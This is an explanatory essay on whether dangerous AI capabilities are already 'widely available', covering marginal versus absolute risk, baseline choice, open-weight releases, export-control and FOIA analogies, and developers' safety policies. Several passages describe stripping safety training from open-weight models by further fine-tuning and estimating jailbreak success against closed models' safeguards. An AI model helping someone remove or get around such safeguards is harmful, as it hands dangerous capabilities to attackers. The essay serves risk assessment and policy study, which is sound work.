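# What evidence shows that a dangerous AI capability is already widely available

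## The claim that others can already do this

An availability claim is the claim that people outside a given developer can already do a particular dangerous thing. AI developers, governments and their critics often use such claims to argue that a model adds little danger. Whether the claim is true can matter a great deal when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's American AI company, put the full weights of its first language model, Inkling, on a public download site on 15 July 2026, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

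Thinking Machines explained its reasons two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Inkling was not one of the most capable models, so the main question was whether publishing it would add material risk beyond that of existing downloadable models. In the company's own tests, Inkling's results were similar to those of other downloadable models. The company also gave four outside organisations early access, and it trained the model further to see how dangerous a determined stranger could make it. It concluded that material extra risk was unlikely. That may well be right, but "others can already do this" combines several claims, and a developer can have good evidence for one of them and hardly any for the rest.

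### The basic terms

A model's capability is what it can do when somebody gets its best performance out of it. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Testing a model with its safeguards in place can greatly understate its capability. In OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave long-form questions about biological threats to gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published in August 2025. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model beat the expert human baseline, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become better at biology.

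gpt-oss and Inkling are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. A closed model is one that people reach only through an interface its developer controls. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block an account or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model the safeguards have to survive in the hands of people who may want to remove them.

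Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the comparison tools. OpenAI uses this idea in its threshold for "High" biological capability, which a model reaches when it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have had, in creating a known biological threat. A model can provide a lot of information about viruses and still give no uplift to a virologist who already knows it, or to a novice who could have found it with a search engine.

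That leaves risk. Absolute risk is the total amount of it, whatever the source. Marginal risk is the part a model adds to some baseline, the baseline being the state of the world, tool or model with which one compares it:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk at the baseline

"Marginal" here means "additional", as in economics, not "small". In a hypothetical case, the yearly chance of a serious attack is 5% at baseline and 5.1% once the model is released, so the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points and the absolute risk is 5.1%. If ten developers in turn each add 0.1 points and compare only with the previous release, each can truthfully report a tiny marginal risk while the total rises to 6%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern in the same paper where they found gpt-oss's marginal risk to be small. Marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline, and people disagree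 about whether that should be a world without modern AI or one that already contains the riskiest released models.

### Three decisions that hang on it

The most familiar use of this claim is to justify a release, as Thinking Machines did and OpenAI had done a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first asked whether bad actors could train the model up to an absolute threshold, High capability in biology, chemistry or cyber. Its safety advisory group concluded that they could not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and answered with an availability claim that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of its tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight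 models ever be safe?* raises the worry that a comparison with whatever else is out rests on "a moving target", and that OpenAI made it under its own internal framework with no outside oversight.

People also use availability claims to argue for weaker safeguards on closed models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months and that attackers can remove the open models' safety training. He also expects attackers to avoid closed models because dedicated teams watch for them there. He concludes that restricting a closed model's cyber abilities would mostly hurt defenders. Saxe would keep monitoring and rapid response to abuse but drop restrictions on who gets the capability. Some developers have included clauses with similar reasoning in their safety policies.

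The claim is also used in arguments about rules. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. That month, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that prohibition is the wrong response.

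Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *Our position on open-weights models*. He also opposes a ban, but he does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks it may help attackers more in biology. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He adds that the testing would have to be global to work. The letter's signatories argue against a prohibition because dangerous capability can come from many places, but the same point can also support a rule that covers everyone.

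### How to examine a marginal risk

Most of this vocabulary goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), a position paper by 25 authors from universities, companies and civil society. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* responded to a stalled debate. Some researchers would show that an open model could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others would answer that the information was already on the internet, but neither group had measured how much the model added. The paper adapts threat modelling, a standard method in computer security, into six steps and applies them to two cases. One of these, the use of AI to find software flaws automatically, shows how the steps fit together.

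1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse and the people who would commit it. Here those are individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers, who have very different resources.
2. **Existing risk.** How bad are things without open models? Attackers already had the advantage of needing only one flaw where defenders must cover them all, and they already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs until it breaks.
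3. **Existing defences.** Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders for reporting bugs, and build their systems in layers so that one flaw does not open everything.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Against that background, what do open models add? In February 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since looking for flaws is often legitimate work and a developer cannot easily tell the two apart.
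5. **Ease of defence.** Defences change in response to a new threat. Language models were already extending the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, which helps whoever owns the software.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on. In this case it depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, on their investing in them, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved.

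Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but in the sixth step they stated their assumption that models would not change the balance between attack and defense. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. An analysis that relies on that assumption now needs to be redone from the fourth step on. This doesn't count against the method, because the assumption was written down where anyone could check it.

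The authors reached the opposite conclusion in their other case, sexual images made of people without their consent. They found that open image models added considerable marginal risk, even though people had used Photoshop for years to make such images and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them before the current image models arrived. Someone could tune an open model to a particular person and share the result, and then people with no skill could use it. Real incidents had followed. Defence also looked hard, because some of these models were small enough to run on a phone.

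The authors then checked seven published studies against the six steps, one for each of seven misuses: spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. The authors said this did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient by themselves to show an increase in risk. People who cite the result as reassurance tend to forget that a study that never measured the baseline also cannot show that a model added no danger.

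This judgement is now dated, since it covers research only up to early 2024, when the paper used Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL as examples of open models. The paper also acknowledges that its framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Even so, the idea spread quickly. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, recorded a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be evaluated as marginal risks. In June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, told policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both the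 framework and the California report. The California report did not dismiss the danger, and noted that evidence of it had grown in the three months since the report's draft.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. They are unlikely to be exaggerating out of hostility to open weights, since three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

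### Three claims in one sentence

In the intimate-imagery case, people correctly said that Photoshop could already make such images, but wrongly concluded that open image models added nothing. They treated the availability claim as a single claim, when it contains at least three: that the capability exists elsewhere, that the relevant people can use it, and that a further release therefore adds no risk.

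Comparative tests are the natural evidence that a capability exists elsewhere, but even their results can be hard to interpret. On biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. It is hard to say whether that gap counts as "at or near", because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results carry error margins of several points. They also did not give the rival models the same extra training, so those models could probably have scored higher than they did. This strengthens the case that others already have the capability, but nobody measured how much higher the rivals could score.

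Test scores do not show whether the relevant people can use a capability. Saxe remarks that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes with traditional techniques. Even if that is true, it does not show that an unskilled loner could do the same, and a new model may help that person most. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a mathematical analysis of open-weight release in which the security value of holding a model back depends on which actors the restriction delays, for how long, and how useful the capability would have been to them.

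Tse and colleagues sort potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, but point out that one group can pass a capability to another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish the model, and ordinary users then need only download it. Evidence on whether others can already do this would have to cover cost, hardware and skill, and preferably include trials in which people from the group in question attempt the task.

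A further release can add risk even when both of the other claims hold. The new model may be cheaper or easier to adapt, or it may work with images and sound where the old one handled only text. Thinking Machines called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and separately examined whether Inkling would make harmful capability easier to use. Wallace and colleagues likewise list as a limitation that they considered only test scores, although models could also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make up answers.

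A capability can also spread without the expected harm following, at least for a while. In the autumn of 2026, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that in his view had reached that level, had been downloadable for over a month with little public sign of damage. A rush of critical software flaws followed, which people nicknamed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed to a flaw in the Firefox browser that researchers had found with GLM-5.3. To do harm with it, an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit. The effect of a capability on risk depends on how often attackers manage those further steps and how fast defenders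 patch, and comparing two models on the same test measures neither.

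## What "widely available" means

In June 2026 Anthropic used the words "widely available" to argue against a government order. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told it to stop giving foreign nationals access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for everybody. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed a report of somebody getting around Fable's safeguards had prompted the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it had reviewed the report and that the level of capability in it was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's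 GPT-5.5)".

This claim was fairly narrow. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known software flaws, and the company said other public models could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It gave no success rates or costs. Six days later, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026) whether the same or a similar capability was present in other public models, including open-weight ones, and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard. The answer to the first question depends on what counts as "present", and for whom.

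### Six conditions

A capability is available to a group of people on a given date if they can get, afford and operate whatever the task requires, such as model weights, an account, a laboratory or written instructions. They must also be able to reach a stated success rate at a stated task, without anyone refusing them or watching closely enough to stop them. "Widely" refers to how many people meet all these conditions.

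Each condition removes a share of the people who met the previous ones. Suppose that 10,000 people would like to use a certain open-weight model to break into company networks. All of them can download it. One in ten can pay for the computers it runs on, which leaves 1,000, and one in five of those can set it up, which leaves 200. Half of the 200 would succeed as often as the definition requires, and somebody would notice and stop a fifth of those 100, which leaves 80. Two people could agree that 10,000 people can get the model and that 80 can do harm with it, and still disagree about whether it is "available".

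Leaving out one condition is enough to make a false claim look true:

| Condition left out | Claim that then looks true | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the means | Any chatbot can explain uranium enrichment, so anyone can do it | A chatbot does not supply centrifuges or uranium |
| Affording them | The weights are free, so the capability is free | The computers may cost thousands of dollars a day |
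| Operating them | The laboratory protocol is online, so a beginner can follow it | A beginner may not notice when a step has gone wrong |
| Success rate | The older model found a serious flaw too | It did so once in a thousand tries, and the new one does so every other time |
| No refusal or watching | A rival's model knows how to do this | It refuses almost everyone, and its developer bans people who keep asking |
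| Date | Open models will catch up within a year | Defenders still have that year to prepare |

The success rate is probably the easiest to forget, because a demonstration needs only one success. The date matters because a claim that is false when somebody makes it can become true a few months later.

### Weights that need a data centre

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but far fewer people can run one that is too big for an ordinary computer. Nathan Lambert made this argument in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in April 2026, after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview had set off new warnings about open models. He listed three things needed to use an open model of that kind: the weights, the computing power to run them, and a harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools. He guessed that running a hypothetical model with 8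 trillion parameters would take around 100 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, at something like $10,000 a day, but asked readers not to take his estimates as ground truth. He argued that far fewer people could get these resources than could download the model, though he granted that there were "still many". He expected the best attackers to get better tools, but not every teenager with an internet connection.

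One reply is that $10,000 a day is cheap for the attackers who matter most. A criminal gang could rent the whole cluster for a weekend for roughly $20,000. Users could also share a cluster. If a hosting company ran the model and split the bill among a thousand customers, each would pay $10 a day, provided the machines could handle the load (Lambert warned that his setup might be very slow). Companies already sell access to open-weight models this way. The harness is less of an obstacle than the hardware, because one capable person can build a good one and publish it for everyone else.

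But a hosting company can see what its customers ask for and can turn them away, so the cheapest way to meet the second condition may not meet the fifth. Someone who rents bare machines and installs the model on them avoids most of that scrutiny, but pays more and needs more skill. On Lambert's figures, an open-weight Mythos would be available to a well-funded criminal group but not to an individual with a laptop, unless a careless host accepted that person as a customer. Those figures date from April 2026 and are for a hypothetical model. He has since had a real one to consider, GLM-5.3, and the cost depends on the size of the smallest model that can do the job.

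### A closed model whose safeguards usually hold

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. By the date of its statement, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Narrower jailbreaks exist, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent them all. It aims to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive, and to catch people who succeed, so it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

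Is the dangerous capability inside such a model available? Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent of the last. Somebody who can try 100 times will get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests and the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. At the same refusal rate, the chance is higher for someone who can try more often, and developers seldom publish how many attempts they allow. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a trick that has worked once tends to work again until somebody fixes it. A single forbidden answer may also be of little use for a task that needs twenty.

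For most people, then, a model like this does not make the capability available. A patient attacker with many accounts may get part of it, and anyone claiming that the capability is available should specify which part. A closed model can also become unavailable, as Fable and Mythos did in June under controls that lasted 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A developer who says "others can already do this" and points to another company's closed model is relying on that company to keep it running with the same safeguards.

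### A skill that a few hundred experts have

Some dangerous capabilities have been available for years without AI, but only to a few hundred specialists. An outsider would have to recruit one of them, and an expert can refuse or go to the police. A model that had the same skill and never refused would therefore add a great deal, even though the skill isn't new.

Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a gate and a ladder to explain this in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff, or, for propaganda, an audience. Almost every actor already has some of the ladder. A state or a well-equipped laboratory has much of it, and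 a novice has very little. AI can supply some of what is missing, for example by writing code or working out why an experiment failed, but not all of it.

The same model can therefore give one actor a dangerous capability while leaving another far short of it. Musheno's example is a study from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This took expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory screening, so Musheno thinks the result is weak evidence of what a malicious novice could soon do. A laboratory that already has all of these might gain quite a lot. He wants testers to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, and to report which physical obstacles remain.

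The ladder is only an analogy, and no one has measured the rungs. Money can buy some of the other things a team needs, but a team may still be stuck because it lacks one skill, however much else it has.

### Scattered facts and criminal markets

Sometimes every fact an attacker needs has been published, but the facts are spread over dozens of papers and nobody has put them together. Anyone with a library card can get the papers, but using them requires knowing which ones matter, noticing where they disagree, and filling in what they leave out. A model that does this work adds what was missing, even if each sentence of its output was already public. Better evidence that the capability is already available would be that people of the relevant kind can assemble the material themselves with a search engine and a few weeks. An existing model that anyone can use might also assemble it for them,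 in which case the assembled version has been available since that model's release.

A tool for sale on a criminal market may come with instructions, but a stranger has to find the seller and win the seller's trust, and may pay for something that doesn't work or end up dealing with an undercover police officer. These are everyday business risks for an established gang, but they could be enough to make the tool unavailable to a first-time buyer. An advertisement shows only that somebody claims to be selling the tool, so good evidence would include completed sales and buyers who got it to work.

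### The export-control test

US export control officials have long had to judge claims that physical goods are already widely available. If China can buy an equally good machine elsewhere, banning American firms from selling it theirs costs the firms money without depriving China of the technology. In the law reproduced in the United States Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019), Congress declared that unilateral controls on goods "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. It also told the commerce secretary to establish a process for checking whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities. The regulations already contained such a process, Part 768. Congress has since largely repealed the 1979 law under which it was written, but a transition clause in the United States Code keeps the old rules in force until they are changed.

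Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a claim has to pass four tests:

- **Available in fact.** The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- **A source outside the United States.**
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective. For a country such as China or Russia, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would make no significant contribution.
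- **Comparable quality.** The item has the characteristics listed for the controlled one and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else that bears on the purpose of the control.

The claimant, usually an exporter or a trade association, first has to supply "reasonable evidence", defined as relevant and credible information, and should address all four tests. Sales receipts, shipping documents, eyewitness reports, samples and comparisons by independent laboratories can all help, but the bureau warns that it usually needs several types of evidence for each test. If the bureau agrees that foreign availability may exist, it collects its own evidence, some of it from intelligence agencies, and recommends whichever finding the evidence supports. The commerce secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide.

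In July 2014 the trade association SEMI claimed that China could already get a type of etching machine used to make computer chips from a Chinese manufacturer. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security opened an assessment that September, consulted other agencies and exporters, and sent people to China, where they visited a producer of the machines and a chip factory that was using one. The government announced in February 2015 that SEMI was right, and a rule in the Federal Register (2015) of 21 May made the equipment eligible for a licence exception. The bureau's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* estimates that two respondents would make such a case, spending an average of 255 hours each.

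Much of this would also work for claims about AI. Two items must be alike in the respect that the control is meant to address, so similar scores on a general intelligence test would not show that two models are equally good at attacking networks. The bureau also went to see the machine working in a factory. The equivalent for a model would be an independent test of the rival said to be just as capable, or a trial with the people said to be able to do the dangerous thing already. Under another rule, an exporter whose licence application has failed can argue that the item is already available abroad, but the secretary will not approve the sale if it would itself make the control ineffective, and exporters may not use the procedure to build up a sufficient quantity bit by bit. A similar rule for AI would catch a series of developers who each justify a release by pointing to the previous one.

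Other parts fit AI models poorly. "Sufficient quantity" makes sense for machines, but one copy of a model's weights can become a million at almost no cost, and the shortages are in computing power and skilled people. The president can also keep a control in place despite foreign availability, for six months at first and up to a further twelve, while American diplomats try to persuade the source country to cut off the supply, but no country can cut off the supply of weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Anthropic's example would also have failed the second test, because GPT-5.5 comes from an American company, and the dispute ended long before a four-month assessment could have finished. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick eased the order on 26 June after reviewing the risk of diversion and deciding that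 appropriate safeguards were in place.

Export law also uses a much cruder definition of availability. The regulations exempt software that has already spread widely, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this exception a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempting models whose weights were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The exemption depended only on whether people could get the weights. That is a reasonable test of what a government can still control, but it does not show who can use the model.

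### The freedom-of-information test

Judges in freedom-of-information cases face a similar argument. The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records, subject to nine exemptions, one of which covers properly classified secrets. Requesters sometimes argue that the secret is already public. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set three conditions for that argument in *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007). The earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information requested, must match that information, and must have been official and documented. Public speculation does not count, "no matter how widespread", and neither does disclosure of similar information.

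Paul Wolf, a historical researcher, wanted the CIA's records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose assassination in 1948 led to riots in Bogotá. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Wolf pointed out that the agency's director had testified about Gaitán before Congress in 1948. The judges let the CIA keep refusing to confirm or deny that it had other records, but not the ones its director had acknowledged in that testimony.

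Here too, the person who says that something is already public must first point to specific public information that appears to duplicate what the agency is withholding. The agency still has the overall burden of justifying its secrecy, but that burden is fairly light in national security cases, because judges give the agency's sworn statements substantial weight and accept a justification that is "logical" or "plausible".

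Arguments about AI would benefit from the same insistence on a match. A claim that another model scores about the same is only a claim of similarity, and similar information was not enough in Wolf's case. Because no two models will ever match exactly, someone has to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter.

The D.C. Circuit explained why the source of a disclosure matters in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021). The case was about whether US intelligence agencies had known of a threat to Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in Istanbul in 2018. A State Department spokesman had said publicly that the United States had no advance knowledge. The court held that his statement did not bind the CIA or the other intelligence agencies, and noted that disclosures by the media, Congress, former employees and foreign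 governments do not bind an agency either. It reasoned that information from outside an agency may be wrong, so confirmation from the agency itself "would remove any lingering doubts".

Confirmation can also help an attacker. Somebody who has found ten conflicting sets of instructions online, nine of them useless, gains a lot from a reliable model that identifies the one that works, although all ten were public. But the courts' demand for an official source should not apply to AI capabilities. The judges were deciding whether an agency had given up its right to withhold information, not whether its enemies already knew it. Stolen weights run just as well as published ones, so a company that refused to count them would overlook a capability that attackers have.

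A related test, the "public domain" standard described in FOIA Wiki's *Waiver and Prior Disclosure*, may fit better. Under this standard, an agency cannot withhold information that somebody has already disclosed and that remains in a permanent public record. Weights that thousands of people have copied would probably meet it, but a closed model would not, because its developer can withdraw it.

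## Which baseline to compare with

Suppose novices using a new model complete a dangerous task in 40% of attempts. How alarming that is depends on how often they would have succeeded otherwise, and there are at least seven possible baselines for that. This table compares the same new model with a different baseline in each row, using invented success rates.

| Baseline | Success rate | What the new model adds | Question it answers | What it hides |
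|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 4% | +36 points | Is the model better than looking things up? | Specialist software, helpful colleagues, other AI models |
| No AI | 6% | +34 | How much has modern AI as a whole changed? | Cancelling this one model would not bring that world back |
| A fixed past year, such as 2023 | 8% | +32 | How far have things moved since then? | Which developers moved them |
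| The developer's own last model | 37% | +3 | What does this upgrade change? | Everything the last model had already added |
| The best open-weight model | 38% | +2 | What would attackers gain over a model nobody can recall? | How dangerous open-weight models have become |
| A competitor's closed model | 42% | −2 | Has another company got this far? | That company's safeguards, and its power to withdraw the model |
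| Human experts | 60% | −20 | Could the model stand in for a specialist? | How few specialists there are, and how few would help |

A developer could truthfully report any of these results. The comparison with human experts differs from the others because it measures how good the model is rather than how much it adds. A model well below expert level can still raise a novice from 6% to 40%.

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tests of weapons and cyber capabilities typically use internet search as the baseline, whether or not the testers say so. The paper suggests that other language models could be a better baseline for deciding whether to release a particular model. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version.

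### Before AI or after it

*Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The first three rows of the table are pre-AI. The best open-weight model is the clearest post-AI case, and the other two models also belong there if they are among the riskiest available. A 2023 baseline is only loosely pre-AI, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already available that year.

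Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. That makes it hard to know what it means to say a model adds little risk. The model could be hardly more useful than a search engine, or it could be very dangerous but little more so than whatever it was compared with. They also worry about developers moving from pre-AI to post-AI baselines, because each new model could then seem to add little risk while the combined risk became unacceptable.

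They make three recommendations. Developers should say which type of baseline they are using, which would take about one sentence. They should be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, which would help outsiders redo the comparison with another baseline. Developers should also prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This is by far the hardest of the three, because no single developer controls the aggregate risk.

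The industry has not settled on a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, describes two approaches in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025): standards fixed at a point in time, and marginal risk. In its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the common threshold for biology is significant help to non-experts compared with "other baseline resources". The forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge for themselves what "significant" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers were still using a mixture of baselines, whereas older safety-critical industries mostly judge risk against fixed criteria and a stable baseline.

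### What Meta, Amazon and Microsoft wrote

Meta has changed its wording the most. Its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios the company identified. Read literally, this is an extreme post-AI baseline. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would uniquely enable any of the scenarios, so neither would cross the threshold.

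Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026. A model now reaches the High threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even if another model could too. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of two ways to reach the Critical threshold, where it applies when Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

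The new document also uses several baselines at once. A catastrophic outcome is in scope only if people could not currently bring it about without general-purpose AI. In the cyber scenarios, Meta asks whether an attack would take significantly less money or time than is "feasible within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities". These two baselines differ because a world without frontier AI could still contain older and weaker models. Meta gives no baseline for the biology scenarios. It also tests a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and other companies', and promises to publish the results as context. Overall, the document sets a pre-AI threshold, supplements it with post-AI information, and is much clearer than the old wording.

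In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025, Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond what published research and existing tools, such as internet search, already provide. That example suggests a pre-AI baseline, but Amazon does not say whether a rival's chatbot, which is also an existing tool, counts. In the invented table, the uplift is 36 points against a pre-AI baseline but could be two if rival chatbots count, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the model crosses Amazon's threshold.

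The thresholds in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) refer to "meaningful uplift" without specifying a baseline. But when Microsoft assesses a model's overall risk, it also considers the uplift over available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". This is the most explicit post-AI wording of the three, and it wisely refers to models that nobody can withdraw. However, the word "currently" means that the baseline changes as new models are released. Microsoft used nearly the same phrase in February 2025, when the leading open-weight models included DeepSeek's R1. By the autumn of 2026 it covered GLM-5.3, so the baseline had risen a long way, but a reader couldn't tell this by comparing the two versions of the policy.

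OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used more definite pre-AI baselines for biological threats. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of excerpts by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes OpenAI's comparison with "tools available in 2021" and Google DeepMind's with a "baseline without generative AI". A policy with a fixed baseline can also have a separate clause about competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found at least six companies whose policies referred to comparisons with competitors.

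### Ten small steps

Suppose that the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% before modern AI, and that each release adds 10% to the risk left by the last. After n releases the risk is

1% × 1.1^n

and since 1.1^10 ≈ 2.59, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6.

| Release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous release | Points added by this release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
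| 1st | 1.10% | 10% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61% | 10% | 0.15 | 61% |
| 10th | 2.59% | 10% | 0.24 | 159% |
| 25th | 10.83% | 10% | 0.98 | 983% |

No developer in this example reports adding more than 10%, so a rule that forbade larger additions would never block a release. Each developer adds 10% of a larger total, so risk rises faster than it would with equal additions. The 25th release would add almost as much risk as there was at the start.

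Part of the problem is expressing the increase as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but recommends expressing the increase in absolute terms. Its example is that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Reporting the increase in points would at least show that the tenth release adds more than twice as much as the first, but not how much the other nine had added.

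Measuring marginal risk in percentage points can also mislead when the total risk is already very high. In the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggests that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two of them it would be 96%, so the third adds just 3.2 points, about a thirty-first of the total. Each of the three can make the same calculation and call itself a minor contributor. The post itself compares AI developers to a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a risk that would not become acceptable because other laboratories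 were careless too.

Ten releases would not necessarily multiply the risk by 2.6. If attackers always use the best model they can get, a release that is no better, cheaper or easier to use than existing ones may add almost no risk. Defences can also improve between releases and lower the total risk. But a developer who compares each release only with the previous one cannot tell whether any of this is happening.

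European transport regulators use a similar principle but allow no increase in risk. Williams and colleagues describe it under its French abbreviation, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art. A series of approvals therefore cannot raise the danger step by step, as repeated 10% allowances can. AI models also tend to accumulate, since a new open-weight model does not remove the old ones from anyone's computer.

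### The case for a post-AI baseline

Still, a post-AI baseline reflects the choice a developer faces. Suppose the yearly risk was 1% before AI, existing open-weight models have raised it to 2%, and a new model would raise it to 2.1%. Against the pre-AI baseline, the risk with the new model is 1.1 percentage points higher. But cancelling the release would only bring the risk down to 2%, a reduction of 0.1 points. A developer that used the larger number would overestimate the benefit of cancelling elevenfold, and might withhold a model useful to defenders for a very small reduction in risk.

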